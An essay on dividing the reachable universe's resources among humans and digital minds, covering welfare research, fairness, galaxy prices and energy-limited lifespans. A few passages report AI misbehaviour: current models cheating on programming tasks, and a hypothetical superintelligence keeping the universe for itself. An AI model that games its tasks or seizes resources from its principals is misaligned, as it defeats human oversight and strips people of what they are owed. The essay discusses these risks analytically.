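Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90% or more therefore requires value to grow slightly more slowly than the logarithm of resources. With logarithmic value, humans would need 0.04% of the stars to get 90% of the possible gain, or nearly 5% of the Sun's output if that were the only resource. Diminishing returns alone are not enough. If value rose with the square root of resources, a person would need four times as much to be twice as well off, but the split would still provide only 1% of the possible gain.

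The utilitarian's side of the split is much less sensitive, since diminishing returns would only make the loss smaller.

In its post, Arb Research objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they get from great wealth to 90%, and guesses that they have diminishing returns in mind. It adds that Bostrom was less sure in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that people's gains would level off, because new technology might offer very good ways of living that use enormous resources. Both papers are tentative, so they don't contradict each other. But nobody knows what a person could do with a star after centuries of new inventions.

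If value grows with the logarithm of resources, it has strange consequences over such a range. Going from 2,500 watts to a million would be only 8% of the possible gain, and would be worth as much as going from 5 million stars to 2 billion. A person who valued resources this way would also trade 5 million stars for a gamble with an 89% chance of 50 billion stars and an 11% chance of going back to an ordinary life. Most people would presumably keep the 5 million stars. If so, their value is closer to bounded than to logarithmic, and the split gives them more than 90% of the possible gain.

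### Whether wants have a ceiling

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. Participants chose a prize in an imaginary lottery, so that they wouldn't worry about having to earn the money. The prizes went up in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). Every prize had the same chance of winning, so the only reason to pick a smaller one was not wanting more.

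In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In a few, including India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Most Americans, however, wanted at least about €95 million, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*. The share of people who took the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. Those who did tended to be younger and live in cities, and they valued power and success more than others did.

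Converted roughly to energy, these wishes are modest compared with the reservations. At a 4% return, $10 million would provide $400,000 a year. The world economy uses about a sixth of a watt for each dollar of yearly output, so spending $400,000 a year would take around 66,000 watts. A million watts would cover that fifteen times over. The $100 billion prize converts to about 660 million watts, and 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each person 7,000 times as much.

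However, the study measured wishes for money, which buys status and other people's time as well as energy. Participants could also only want things they could imagine, and nobody in 2022 could put a price on a cure for ageing or a new kind of experience. And $100 billion was the highest option on the list, so the people who chose it may have wanted more.

Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel (2022) removed the upper limit in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?* by asking 333 British adults how much they would like to win in a lottery that could pay out all the money in the world. The answers ranged from nothing to a googol pounds (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), with a median of £10 million. In a second experiment, each participant imagined winning one of five amounts and rated how happy they would be. Expected happiness peaked at £10 million and was lower for £10 billion and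 £10 trillion. In later experiments, some groups' expected happiness peaked at different amounts or didn't fall in the same way.

The fall at the top may come from a fear of being rich when nobody else is. A person with £10 trillion in today's world might reasonably worry about kidnappers, begging letters and friends who no longer behave like friends. A reservation that gave everybody the same amount would remove much of this worry, so the results don't show that 5 trillion watts each would make people miserable.

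People seem to set limits on more than money. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of qualities such as happiness, freedom and health on scales from 0 to 100. Average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. Fewer than one person in ten chose the maximum for happiness, though over a third did for health. Even when people imagined having a pill for eternal youth, the median person wanted to live to 120, though 29% wanted to live forever.

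Studies of how people with money feel suggest the opposite. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), by the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, found that well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and as steeply for high earners as for low ones. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported a later comparison in which millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year.

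The later comparison covered more than 33,000 working Americans and two groups from older studies, one of millionaires and one of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, life satisfaction averaged just over 4 out of 7 for people with low incomes and nearly 6 for the richest. The gap in satisfaction between rich and middle-income people was almost three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people. Killingsworth says the comparison doesn't prove that the money caused the happiness. Happiness, good health or a good family may help people get rich.

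Some people with hardly any money are also satisfied with their lives. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* describes surveys of communities outside the industrial economy, many of them Indigenous. Some of these communities report satisfaction as high as in the richest countries. How much a good life requires evidently depends on how people live.

Another reason economists doubt that wants run out is that new wants may replace satisfied ones. Richard Easterlin used an American survey from 1975 to 1991 to argue that people always wanted about two more items than they had from a list of ten, such as a second car or a holiday home. Bain and Bongiorno's *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* reanalysed the data for all 11,865 participants and reached a different conclusion. Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that people with higher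 incomes had fewer unsatisfied wants, and many had none. Reviewers pointed out that a list of ten goods can't include everything a person might want. But the survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, and only about half did.

The evidence strongly supports diminishing returns and more weakly supports a ceiling. Killingsworth's straight line fits the logarithmic case, but his data cover a tiny part of the distance to 5 million stars, which would supply nearly 10^30 times a person's present power. The line would also reach the top of a seven-point scale very early. If it takes a thousandfold rise in income to go from 4 to 6, a further thirtyfold rise would reach 7. After that, either satisfaction stops rising or life improves in ways the scale can't measure.

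### Whether the split is fair

One ten-thousandth of all resources would still give each person an enormous amount. If everyone alive split 0.01% of the Sun's output equally, each person's share could run about 240 billion minds at 20 watts each. If some of those minds were as conscious as a human and had the same hopes, they could fairly ask why one human should get as much as 240 billion of them.

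Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles that would forbid treating a mind as less important because of what it is made of or how it came to exist, if it functions as a human mind does and has the same conscious experience. They also consider several defences of human privilege. One is that communities often favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But people once used similar reasoning to justify oppression, and the argument might not favour humans, since someone may be closer to a digital colleague than to a stranger on another continent.

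The Arb Research post offers a defence based on need. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more resources to live than digital minds do, a larger income for humans could be fair too. This defence could justify modest amounts, such as giving a person in a shelter 500 times as much power as an upload. But need alone cannot justify 0.01% of the Sun's output, which is about 500 million times what shelters for everybody would use.

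The rest needs another justification. Bostrom and Shulman argue that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment, since people may owe more to their own children and must keep promises even when breaking them would benefit someone else more. An agreement made before the digital minds existed might count as such a promise, although those minds would not have been party to it. Bostrom and Shulman themselves defend the split as a practical compromise under moral uncertainty, which might be reasonable even if it isn't ideal. They compare it to supporting minorities that are expensive to keep, such as white rhinos and the British royal family.

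### Keeping the bargain once outnumbered

Even a fair agreement could fail if digital minds voted to change the property laws. Software is easy to copy, so in a democracy they could soon vastly outnumber humans. *No Easy Eutopia* lists this among the ways a future could go wrong on views that give human values special importance.

Humans' small share gives them some protection. A utilitarian government that already had 99.99% of resources could gain only the remaining 0.01% by breaking the agreement. If breaking it carried more than a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing everything, for example in a war, the government would do better to keep it. But if humans became weak enough, breaking the agreement might no longer be risky, and they would lose this protection.

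The speed of digital minds would make the problem worse. Suppose they live a thousand times as fast as people, and a war or revolution overturns property rights once in every century they experience. Upheavals would then come about every five weeks, and a human would have to survive about 800 of them to reach age 80. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman think human security would require extremely stable institutions.

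They suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, but the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and have the more skilled side inspect it. This would prevent the more skilled side from hiding a flaw, but the less skilled side would have to be capable of building such a system.

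Another approach is to ensure that most digital minds *want* to protect humans. People would then depend on the goodwill of the majority, which would last if each generation of minds passed it on to the next. It is less clear whether it is right to design minds this way, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, because there is no natural default. A digital mind also need not have suppressed desires that conflict with the ones its makers chose.

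### People who never have enough

The split works badly for anyone who values resources linearly, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that such people need not be altruists. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies, or want larger monuments than a rival's. People with these preferences would prefer a one-in-5,000 chance of getting everything to a guaranteed 0.01%.

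Forethought also expects linear wants to become more important as people grow richer. Once someone has satisfied every want that levels off, any further resources go to wants that don't. Even then, the split could give people most of what they value, because the want that determines how someone spends their next star may be only a small part of what they value. Suppose a comfortable life with friends provides 99% of the value a person would get from having everything, and a growing collection of stars provides the other 1%. That person would use nearly all their stars for the collection, but the split would still give them about 99% of the possible gain.

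The timing of an agreement may therefore matter a great deal. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, many would be content with goods whose value levels off as they get more of them. If they bargained once they were rich, they would already have those goods and would argue only about the stars. Unless the same stars can serve both groups' purposes, trade also does little for two groups that value resources linearly, because giving 0.01% to one takes it from the other.

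A moral view that caps total value can still be almost linear in practice. If the cap applies to the whole universe, including any distant civilizations that humans will never meet, everything that starts from Earth may be so small a part of the total that its value rises almost in proportion to the resources it uses. On such a view, as on utilitarianism, giving humans one ten-thousandth of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything.

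The 99.99% figure may not hold on some other bounded views, because they count good and bad things separately. In one of Forethought's examples, a single happy solar system achieves more than half of the greatest possible value. If bad things count in the same way, a single solar system of misery does as much harm, however many happy galaxies surround it. On this view, one person with 5 million stars could ruin the future by using one of them for cruelty. Its supporters could accept the split only if there were rules about what people may do with their stars. Shulman and Bostrom want a similar safeguard for the whole universe. They think any policy with broad support would include measures against large-scale misery, even if humans had to make some sacrifices.

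## A moon or a galaxy for every person

A ten-thousandth of the endowment is 5 million stars per person, which is hard to picture. People who informally discuss dividing up space usually talk about giving everyone a whole object, such as a moon, a star or a galaxy. These differ greatly in scale. The Sun has 27 million times the mass of the Moon, and the Milky Way gives off as much light as 100 billion Suns.

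### A moon each

The moon comes from Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), an essay for well-off people in Silicon Valley. Some of them fear that anyone who isn't extremely rich when AI takes over the economy will belong to a "permanent underclass". Alexander expects either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only a small chance that a few oligarchs will own everything. Even then, he thinks his readers would be fine, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. At worst, they would each own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

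Alexander is half joking about giving everyone a moon, but we can calculate how much matter it would take. Our own moon has a surface of 38 million square kilometres, about as much as Africa and Australia together. That is two billion times each person's share of Earth's dry land today. Eight billion such moons would have the mass of about 300 Suns. Breaking up all four rocky planets of the Solar System would provide enough material for about 160 moons, or one for every 50 million people.

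Stars are mostly hydrogen and helium, which don't make rock. Heavier elements are about 1.4% of the Sun's mass, so the moons would use up the heavy elements of about 21,000 Sun-like stars, or 5 × 10^-17 of the 4 × 10^20 stars within reach. Exact copies of the Moon would take about 90,000 stars, because silicon and magnesium would run out first. Dismantling stars is also slow, because lifting a star's gas against its own gravity takes as much energy as the star emits in tens of millions of years. Planets are an easier source. If other stars have as much rock around them as the Sun does, the planets of 50 million stars would be enough, and the stars could keep shining.

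Light is much less of a problem. A moon at Earth's distance from the Sun catches 1.3 × 10^16 watts, so 8 billion of them would need only about a quarter of the Sun's output.

Nearly all of a moon's matter lies underground, where its main use to the owner is to provide gravity only a sixth as strong as Earth's. Rotating habitats could provide the same area of land with far less matter, because spin replaces gravity. If the habitats had a mass of ten tonnes per square metre of land, roughly the mass of the air above each square metre of Earth, matching the land area of 8 billion moons would need about a tenth of the heavy elements in one Sun.

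An oligarch could therefore easily provide Alexander's worst case. A tenth of the Milky Way contains at least 10 billion stars, so someone who gave that much away could give everyone a star, or give everyone a moon and have almost all of the gift left over. But the pledge is voluntary, and it would be hard to enforce against someone who owned whole galaxies.

### A star each

Giving every person a star would take 8 billion stars, or 2 × 10^-11 of the total. With the lowest of the earlier estimates, 10^18 reachable stars, the share would still be less than one part in a hundred million. The Milky Way could supply them all. Giving each person as much light as the Sun emits would take 8% of the galaxy's light.

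Giving every living person a star would use up as much of the endowment as would be lost by launching the first probes 40 days later. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would mean a delay of about a month, so anyone who would accept that delay has little reason to call a star for each person extravagant.

The share grows in proportion to the number of stars per person, and it stays small for a long way beyond one.

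| What each person gets | Stars used in total | Share of 4 × 10^20 stars | Delay that would lose as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moon's area of land in habitats | 0.1 | 3 × 10^-22 | under a ten-thousandth of a second |
| A solid moon | 21,000 | 5 × 10^-17 | 9 seconds |
| A star | 8 billion | 2 × 10^-11 | 40 days |
| 1,000 stars | 8 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^-8 | 110 years |
| 5 million stars | 4 × 10^16 | 0.01% | 550,000 years |
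| 500 million stars | 4 × 10^18 | 1% | about 50 million years |
| An average galaxy (20 billion stars) | 1.6 × 10^20 | 40% | nearly 3 billion years |

The reservation becomes large enough for other claimants to notice somewhere between 5 million and 500 million stars per person, though the table shows no sharp cutoff. Five hundred million stars would make a small galaxy, like some of the Milky Way's satellites.

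### A galaxy each

The 40% figure includes Ord's many faint galaxies, so a person who expected something like the Milky Way would usually be disappointed.

| What counts as a galaxy | Number within reach | Share needed for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Any galaxy, by Ord's count | 20 billion | 40% |
| A bright galaxy, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count for the fastest probes | 4.13 billion | 194% |
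| A Milky Way's worth of light, from 4 × 10^20 Suns | 4 billion | 200% |
| A Milky Way's worth of light, from Ord's total | 1 billion | 800% |

In three of the four rows, there aren't enough galaxies for everyone alive now. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) points to another difficulty, the speed of light. Half of the reachable galaxies are more than 13 billion light years away, and an owner who stayed on Earth would never receive a message from most of them.

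Light leaving now can cover 16.5 billion light years, and a message and its reply together can travel no farther than that. An owner can therefore get a reply only from galaxies within half that distance. That region has an eighth of the volume and contains about 2.5 billion galaxies, fewer than one for every three people. Ten exchanges of messages would be possible only within a twentieth of the full distance, which would leave 2.5 million galaxies, or one for every 3,200 people.

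Some owners would be happy to send a copy of themselves with the probe. Others might only want their galaxy to contain something good, and wouldn't need to hear about it. But galaxies are scarce for anyone who hopes to visit theirs, or even to get a photograph of it.

### What a galaxy might sell for

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2026 that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. He calls this a weakly held guess. He can state a future price in today's money because an auction's outcome depends on each bidder's share of the world's wealth. Someone who owns a ten-billionth of that wealth now and earns the average return will still own a ten-billionth later, however much the economy grows.

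For the upper figure, Kwa divides the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies, which gives $25,000 each. This assumes that all the galaxies together would be worth as much as everything else people own. Counting only investable assets, about $260 trillion, gives $13,000. The lower figure is 1% of the upper one. If a few buyers bought the universe for less than that, he expects whoever held power a thousand years later to declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes. Between those limits, the price would depend on people's tastes. Some would value a galaxy 10 billion light years away almost as much as a near one, while others would give up both for a little more of the Earth.

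Ord's 20 billion are Milky Way equivalents, measured by ordinary matter, much of which is thin gas between the galaxies. If buyers cared only about starlight, his total would leave a billion Milky Ways to sell, and the upper price would be $500,000.

The upper figure amounts to an equal division. Average wealth is about $60,000 per person, which at $25,000 a galaxy buys roughly 2.5 galaxies, and 20 billion galaxies divided among 8 billion people is also 2.5. But most people own much less than the average. At the lower price, the whole reachable universe would sell for $5 trillion, so an investor with $500 billion could buy a tenth of it. A lower price makes it easier for an ordinary person to own a galaxy, but also for a few people to own nearly all of them.

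Kwa's main doubt is whether ordinary people can earn the average return. If they can't, the very rich or AI systems might own so many galaxies that few people would have even one. Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had been telling people at dinner parties for years that he was saving up to buy galaxies, and that he promised one to his wife. In July 2026 his hedge fund, which had bought AI shares with borrowed money, lost more than two-thirds of its value. On Kwa's reasoning, an investor whose savings shrank that much while the market held steady could afford less than a third as many galaxies as before. One fund is weak evidence about the average investor, but its loss shows that people who expect AI to transform the economy can still lose their share of it.

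Readers of Kwa's estimate had deeper objections. One argued that owners don't keep unattended wealth for long, because it passes gradually to the people who manage it or suddenly to revolutionaries. Another pointed out that investors earn returns today because industry needs their capital. If a machine could build almost anything from raw matter and the right instructions, owners of old capital would have much less bargaining power. Somebody replied that whoever controlled more matter and energy in the Solar System would also have more military power, which would keep ownership meaningful. That seems right for whoever controls the machines, but shares in an index fund don't give a person that control.

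*Dos Capital*, an essay on the same debate, lists what would have to happen for investors to end up owning galaxies. AI and robots must replace all labour while returns on capital stay high. Humans must survive, remain the main owners of capital and still invest sensibly when machines can outthink them. Governments must not redistribute much, and everybody must respect private property indefinitely and on any scale. If there were seven such conditions, each independent and 80% likely, the chance of all of them holding would be about a fifth. They aren't really independent, so this only illustrates how quickly plausible assumptions become doubtful when combined.

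### Shares, sales and waiting periods in "AI 2040"

The most detailed proposal for dividing space accompanies *AI 2040*, the scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project lists the plan under "speculative analysis" and covers the subject in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project kept it out of the main text because a discussion of which kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

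By then, as Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario, every person already has a minimum income on Earth from a dividend tied to computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. At the world's present energy use per dollar, $1.6 million a year would correspond to about 270,000 watts, roughly a quarter of Shulman's million watts.

In the epilogue, people hold claims on space and may sell them. Some trade distant galaxies for property on Earth and others buy up those galaxies, so permanent ownership of the universe ends up reflecting how wealth was distributed before advanced AI. Owners face limits, including bans on torture and slavery, though according to the supplement, superintelligent AI might have to work out exactly what those terms cover.

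The supplement discusses ways to soften the result, including a waiting period before anyone can sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic. The resources could also be released in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. The epilogue mentions a plan to give 10% to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement argues that if people expect their shares to depend on their bargaining power, they will spend the most dangerous years competing for position when they should be cooperating.

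Releasing the resources a tenth at a time would lose very little at first. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, six-tenths of the resources would have owners after a million years. Even if nobody had sent a probe by then, cosmic expansion would have put only 0.02% of the reachable universe out of reach. The last tenth would be allocated after 10 billion years, when most of it would be unreachable for anyone who had waited until then to send probes. Probes would have to leave early and hold those galaxies in trust until someone decided who owned them.

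In a July 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, one writer calls the scenario far better than the future they expect, but rejects this part. They argue that a permanent underclass is wrong even if its members are rich by present standards, partly because extra resources may buy extra years of life. They add that the wealthy end up in control of space only because people can trade claims on it for things on Earth, and that whether to allow such trades is a choice. They propose giving everyone a share that they cannot sell, pledge as collateral or lease for a thousand years.

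Such rules have precedents. American law stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits, and many countries ban the sale of organs. The reply cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. People would probably be even more tempted to sell distant galaxies, since the first probe might not arrive for billions of years and a buyer could offer them a house now.

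The reply acknowledges that making shares unsellable also blocks trades that would leave both sides better off. Someone with no use for a galaxy could not trade it for a cottage by the sea. The reply answers that we already forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, however willing they are, and that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, such as having machines mine it and send the output home. That works for a nearby star, but it is physically impossible for seven out of eight galaxies, because not even light could make the return journey.

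The second proposal in the reply is to assign only the first 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. The first shell contains perhaps ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. If builders could use the stars' own matter, there would be more than enough for a moon each. Later rounds could correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and there would be plenty of time between rounds because probes travelling near the speed of light would take about a thousand years to cross each shell. A reader objected that people could win later rounds by copying themselves, and the writer suggested treating all the copies of a person as one claimant.

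The division of the Americas gives a historical reason to worry about the first round. *Carving up the future* recalls that Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty dividing the Americas between them. They had no maps, and Columbus insisted the land was Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese because of the line they drew. Nobody consulted the people who lived there, and England and France later ignored the treaty. The essay begins by advising readers not to settle for fewer than three galaxies. If all 8 billion people followed that advice, they would need 24 billion galaxies, more than Ord's total count.

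### Whether anyone would honour the deeds

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) rejects the premise, shared by all these plans, that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. He thinks people who expect to exchange AI shares for moons and galaxies lack imagination. In the discussion of his post, he asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that could either keep the universe and do what it liked with it, or give it to the less capable species that had built the AI by trial and error. He doubts that it would give the universe away.

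Alexander agreed that property might not survive but defended planning for the case in which it does. If AI systems pursue goals of their own, he argued, nobody gets anything. If they care about the moral good, they might redistribute all wealth, but no company is trying to build such a system. He thinks there is also a strong possibility that AI will keep following its spec, the developer's written description of how it should behave, which includes serving its users and obeying the law. Government and business would then continue much as before. Money would too, because the people in charge are rich and nobody would have time to replace the system.

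Other participants doubted this. Current AI models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't fully absorbed their instructions. A document written for chatbots also may not govern a superintelligence. Even a perfectly obedient AI might not protect shareholders, because whoever controlled the AI systems could displace investors, as industrialists displaced landed aristocrats during an earlier technological change.

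Alexander's possibility can't be ruled out, but it requires the law to keep binding the world's most powerful actors through the largest shift of power in history. Legal title would give investors little help, since no court today recognizes anyone's ownership of a galaxy and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming objects in space as their territory. Reserving resources for every person depends less on existing law than buying galaxies does, because whoever ends up controlling the resources, human or machine, could give each person a star using 2 × 10^-11 of the total, even if nobody had honoured old share certificates.

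If people did agree on a division, they would have to enforce it across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that when an aggressor conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may take millions of years to find out and respond, and each would prefer to let somebody else do the fighting. It develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every probe carry a superintelligent guardian to stop colonists from launching probes to seize what belongs to others. The guardian would have to remain stronger than anything the colonists built. The essay lists serious drawbacks. A bad rule might last forever, one flaw in the design could endanger every colony at once, and the guardian would need to watch all large industry. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

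Designing a trustworthy guardian might also delay the first launch. A delay of one year would lose nine times as many stars as it would take to give one to every person, and a delay of a century would lose 900 times as many. Protecting the reservation could therefore easily use more of the endowment than the reservation itself. Nearby property would be easier to protect, because help could reach a star elsewhere in the Milky Way in thousands or tens of thousands of years, while the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away.

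### Enough for everyone or the same for everyone

Alexander and the July critic agree that the poorest person in the future that *AI 2040* describes would be rich, but they disagree about whether that is enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that inequality above that level is not bad in itself. On that view, people need a floor, an amount that secures a good life whatever anyone else owns. Giving each person a moon would set that floor very high, and giving each person a star would set it absurdly high.

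The case for dividing everything equally rests on justice. Nobody made the galaxies, so it is hard to see why one person should own a million of them because their investments did well in the decade when AI arrived. This is a strong argument against letting present wealth decide who owns them, and it doesn't depend on whether a moon is pleasant to live on.

Giving every existing human a star would use 2 × 10^-11 of the stars, while dividing all the stars equally among them would use 50 billion times as many. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's argument for generosity supports a star each as a floor, because that leaves almost everything for people with other aims. It doesn't support equal division, which would leave a believer in hedonium only the galaxies that individual owners chose to hand over. It also falls far short of justifying a galaxy each, which would use 40% of the galaxies.

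The argument from justice may also apply to more than the 8 billion people alive today. If investing early doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share, it is unclear why being born early would. People born later, and perhaps digital minds, could make the same claim, and an equal division among people alive today would exclude them just as an auction would.

Equality is also hard to maintain. Robert Nozick imagined a society that starts with a distribution everyone accepts, in which a million basketball fans each choose to pay a little extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up rich, and Nozick asks who could complain, since everyone paid freely. The same argument would justify the wealth of people who bought galaxies from willing sellers. The Russian vouchers are a good reply to it when the sellers are poor or don't understand what they have, but a weaker one when they already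 have a secure minimum and good advice.

Someone who cares only about the minimum each person gets still has a reason to worry about inequality, because property brings power. A reader of the July reply argued that the rich tend to use what they have to take more, often legally, by getting laws passed in their favour. An owner of a million galaxies could easily take a star from someone who had only one. Whoever guarantees the minimum therefore has to be stronger than the largest owners or stop anyone from owning that much.

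One compromise is to make only the floor unsellable. If each person had one star that they could never sell or lose, the ban on sales would cover 2 × 10^-11 of the stars, and people could trade the rest. The person who wanted a cottage by the sea could sell a galaxy and keep the star. This would prevent destitution with almost no loss to trade, but it would not satisfy anybody who objects to a neighbour owning a million times as much. Raising the floor would not satisfy them either if the neighbour still owned far more.

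## Lives without a fixed end and families without a fixed size

A guarantee of a star or a million watts for each person must also specify how long it lasts and whether it covers that person's children. The duration makes surprisingly little difference to the resources required, but no amount of resources is enough if the guarantee covers every descendant, however many there are.

### Fuel for 100 trillion years

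A million watts for each of 8 billion people is 8 × 10^15 watts. Over 100 trillion years, or 3.2 × 10^21 seconds, that adds up to 2.5 × 10^37 joules. The Sun will release about 1.2 × 10^44 joules by fusion during its ten billion years as an ordinary star, so this is about one five-millionth of the energy from one Sun-like star.

The share is tiny because stars burn their fuel far faster than people need. The Sun's output is 48 billion times the reservation, so its fuel would last 48 billion times as long if it were used only as fast as people needed it.

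Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, estimates that reactors could also get 4.9 × 10^40 joules from the hydrogen and helium in the Solar System's four giant planets.

| Stock of fuel | How long it would give 8 billion people a million watts each |
|---|---|
| The giant planets | 2 × 10^17 years |
| One Sun-like star | 5 × 10^20 years |
| 100 billion Sun-like stars, roughly the Milky Way | 5 × 10^31 years |
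| 4 × 10^20 Sun-like stars | 2 × 10^41 years |

Even the smallest stock in the table would last 2,000 times as long as the 100 trillion years.

The Sun burns its fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy, so a civilization that wants fuel for later has to save some. One method is star lifting, which means removing gas from a star so that the rest burns more slowly. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) calculates that this could add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's ordinary life and keep many small stars shining for trillions of years. David Criswell proposed the idea in 1985. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he thought it could support a civilization that used power on the scale of a planet for up to 2 million times the present age of the universe, or nearly 3 × 10^16 years.

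Using fuel that isn't already burning would be simpler. Reactors that fused hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, would need hydrogen with about half the mass of the Moon to supply power for 100 trillion years. Jupiter has more than 30,000 times as much, and hydrogen doesn't degrade in storage. Even if the reactors wasted 99% of the energy, the supply would use only 2 × 10^-5 of the energy one star releases. Maintenance looks harder than fuel supply, since reactors that each lasted a thousand years would need replacing 100 billion times.

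By the end of those 100 trillion years, the sky would be almost dark. Adams and Laughlin (1996) calculate in *A Dying Universe* that by about then, normal star formation will have ended and the smallest stars will be burning out. But brown dwarfs, objects slightly too light to become stars, will still have nearly all their hydrogen. One with a twentieth of the Sun's mass could supply the reservation for more than 10^20 years.

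The living Earth will need protection much sooner, because the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in about a billion years. Harry proposes a giant sunshade, with fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere to power an artificial sun. Lighting the Earth this way for 100 trillion years would use about 1% of the fuel in the giant planets. He admits that nearly everything on Earth would die within hours if the shade failed, although he describes a spare.

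The last two rows of the table are much less realistic than the others. Adams and Laughlin expect most stars to drift out of the galaxy after about 10^19 years, so someone would have to keep the fuel together. Distant fuel is even harder to collect. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, notes that within about 100 billion years, cosmic expansion will put everything beyond the Local Group permanently out of reach. He suggests using the stars' own energy to bring them home before then. At up to a tenth of the speed of light, this could bring in stars from as far as 210 million light years away, but a region of that radius has only about two millionths of the volume of the affectable universe. The figure of 2 × 10^41 years is therefore possible only if people, or copies of them, live wherever the fuel is.

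The hydrogen fuel itself might not last that long, because its protons might decay. *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020) reports that physicists at the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan looked for such decays and found none. For the main type they looked for, this means a proton's lifetime must be more than 2.4 × 10^34 years. Almost no hydrogen would therefore be lost to this type of decay over 100 trillion years, but nobody knows whether any would still exist after 10^41 years.

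### Whether a small share means an early death

The July 2026 critic of *AI 2040*, who wanted to stop people from selling their shares of space, thinks comparisons of luxury miss the point. A bigger mansion soon stops making anyone happier, but extra years of life may keep their value. A mind needs energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The owner of one galaxy can therefore live only about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand.

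Another LessWrong writer made the same argument that year. The writer imagined the rich sending soldiers to take all the timber before winter, leaving the poor to freeze, and compared the poor to a person who runs out of energy after 100 billion years because others took fuel that would have lasted 10 trillion. Both spans sound like forever today, but the writer thinks the death would feel just as unfair when it came.

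*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, combines this with a more hopeful view. It argues that superintelligent AIs that cared slightly about humanity could easily give people an excellent quality of life with few resources. But a small share of resources would still limit how long people lived after the stars burned out, and keep them from ever growing into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge.

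The physics behind the argument is simple:

lifespan = energy held / power used.

A person who used a million watts could live for 4 × 10^30 years on the energy of one Sun-like star, or 8 × 10^40 years on that of an average galaxy of 20 billion stars.

Freeman Dyson suggested a way round this in 1979. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* describes the scaling law he relied on. If a mind runs at half the temperature, it thinks half as fast but uses only a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half the energy. A mind that kept cooling as the universe cooled, and hibernated while it shed its waste heat, might have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. If that were possible, someone with the energy of one star could live as long as someone with the energy of a galaxy.

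A civilization probably can't live forever on finite energy by endlessly slowing down, as Dyson proposed. *Forecast for the Next Eon* explains that a universe whose expansion accelerates has a minimum temperature, and cooling anything below it uses up energy. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that any civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy, however the universe expands, and so can sustain only a finite amount of conscious life. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* accepts their conclusion that Dyson's endless slowing down is physically impossible. Once every mind runs as cold as it can, the amount of life is again proportional to the energy available. The critic is therefore right that resources limit lifespan in the very long run.

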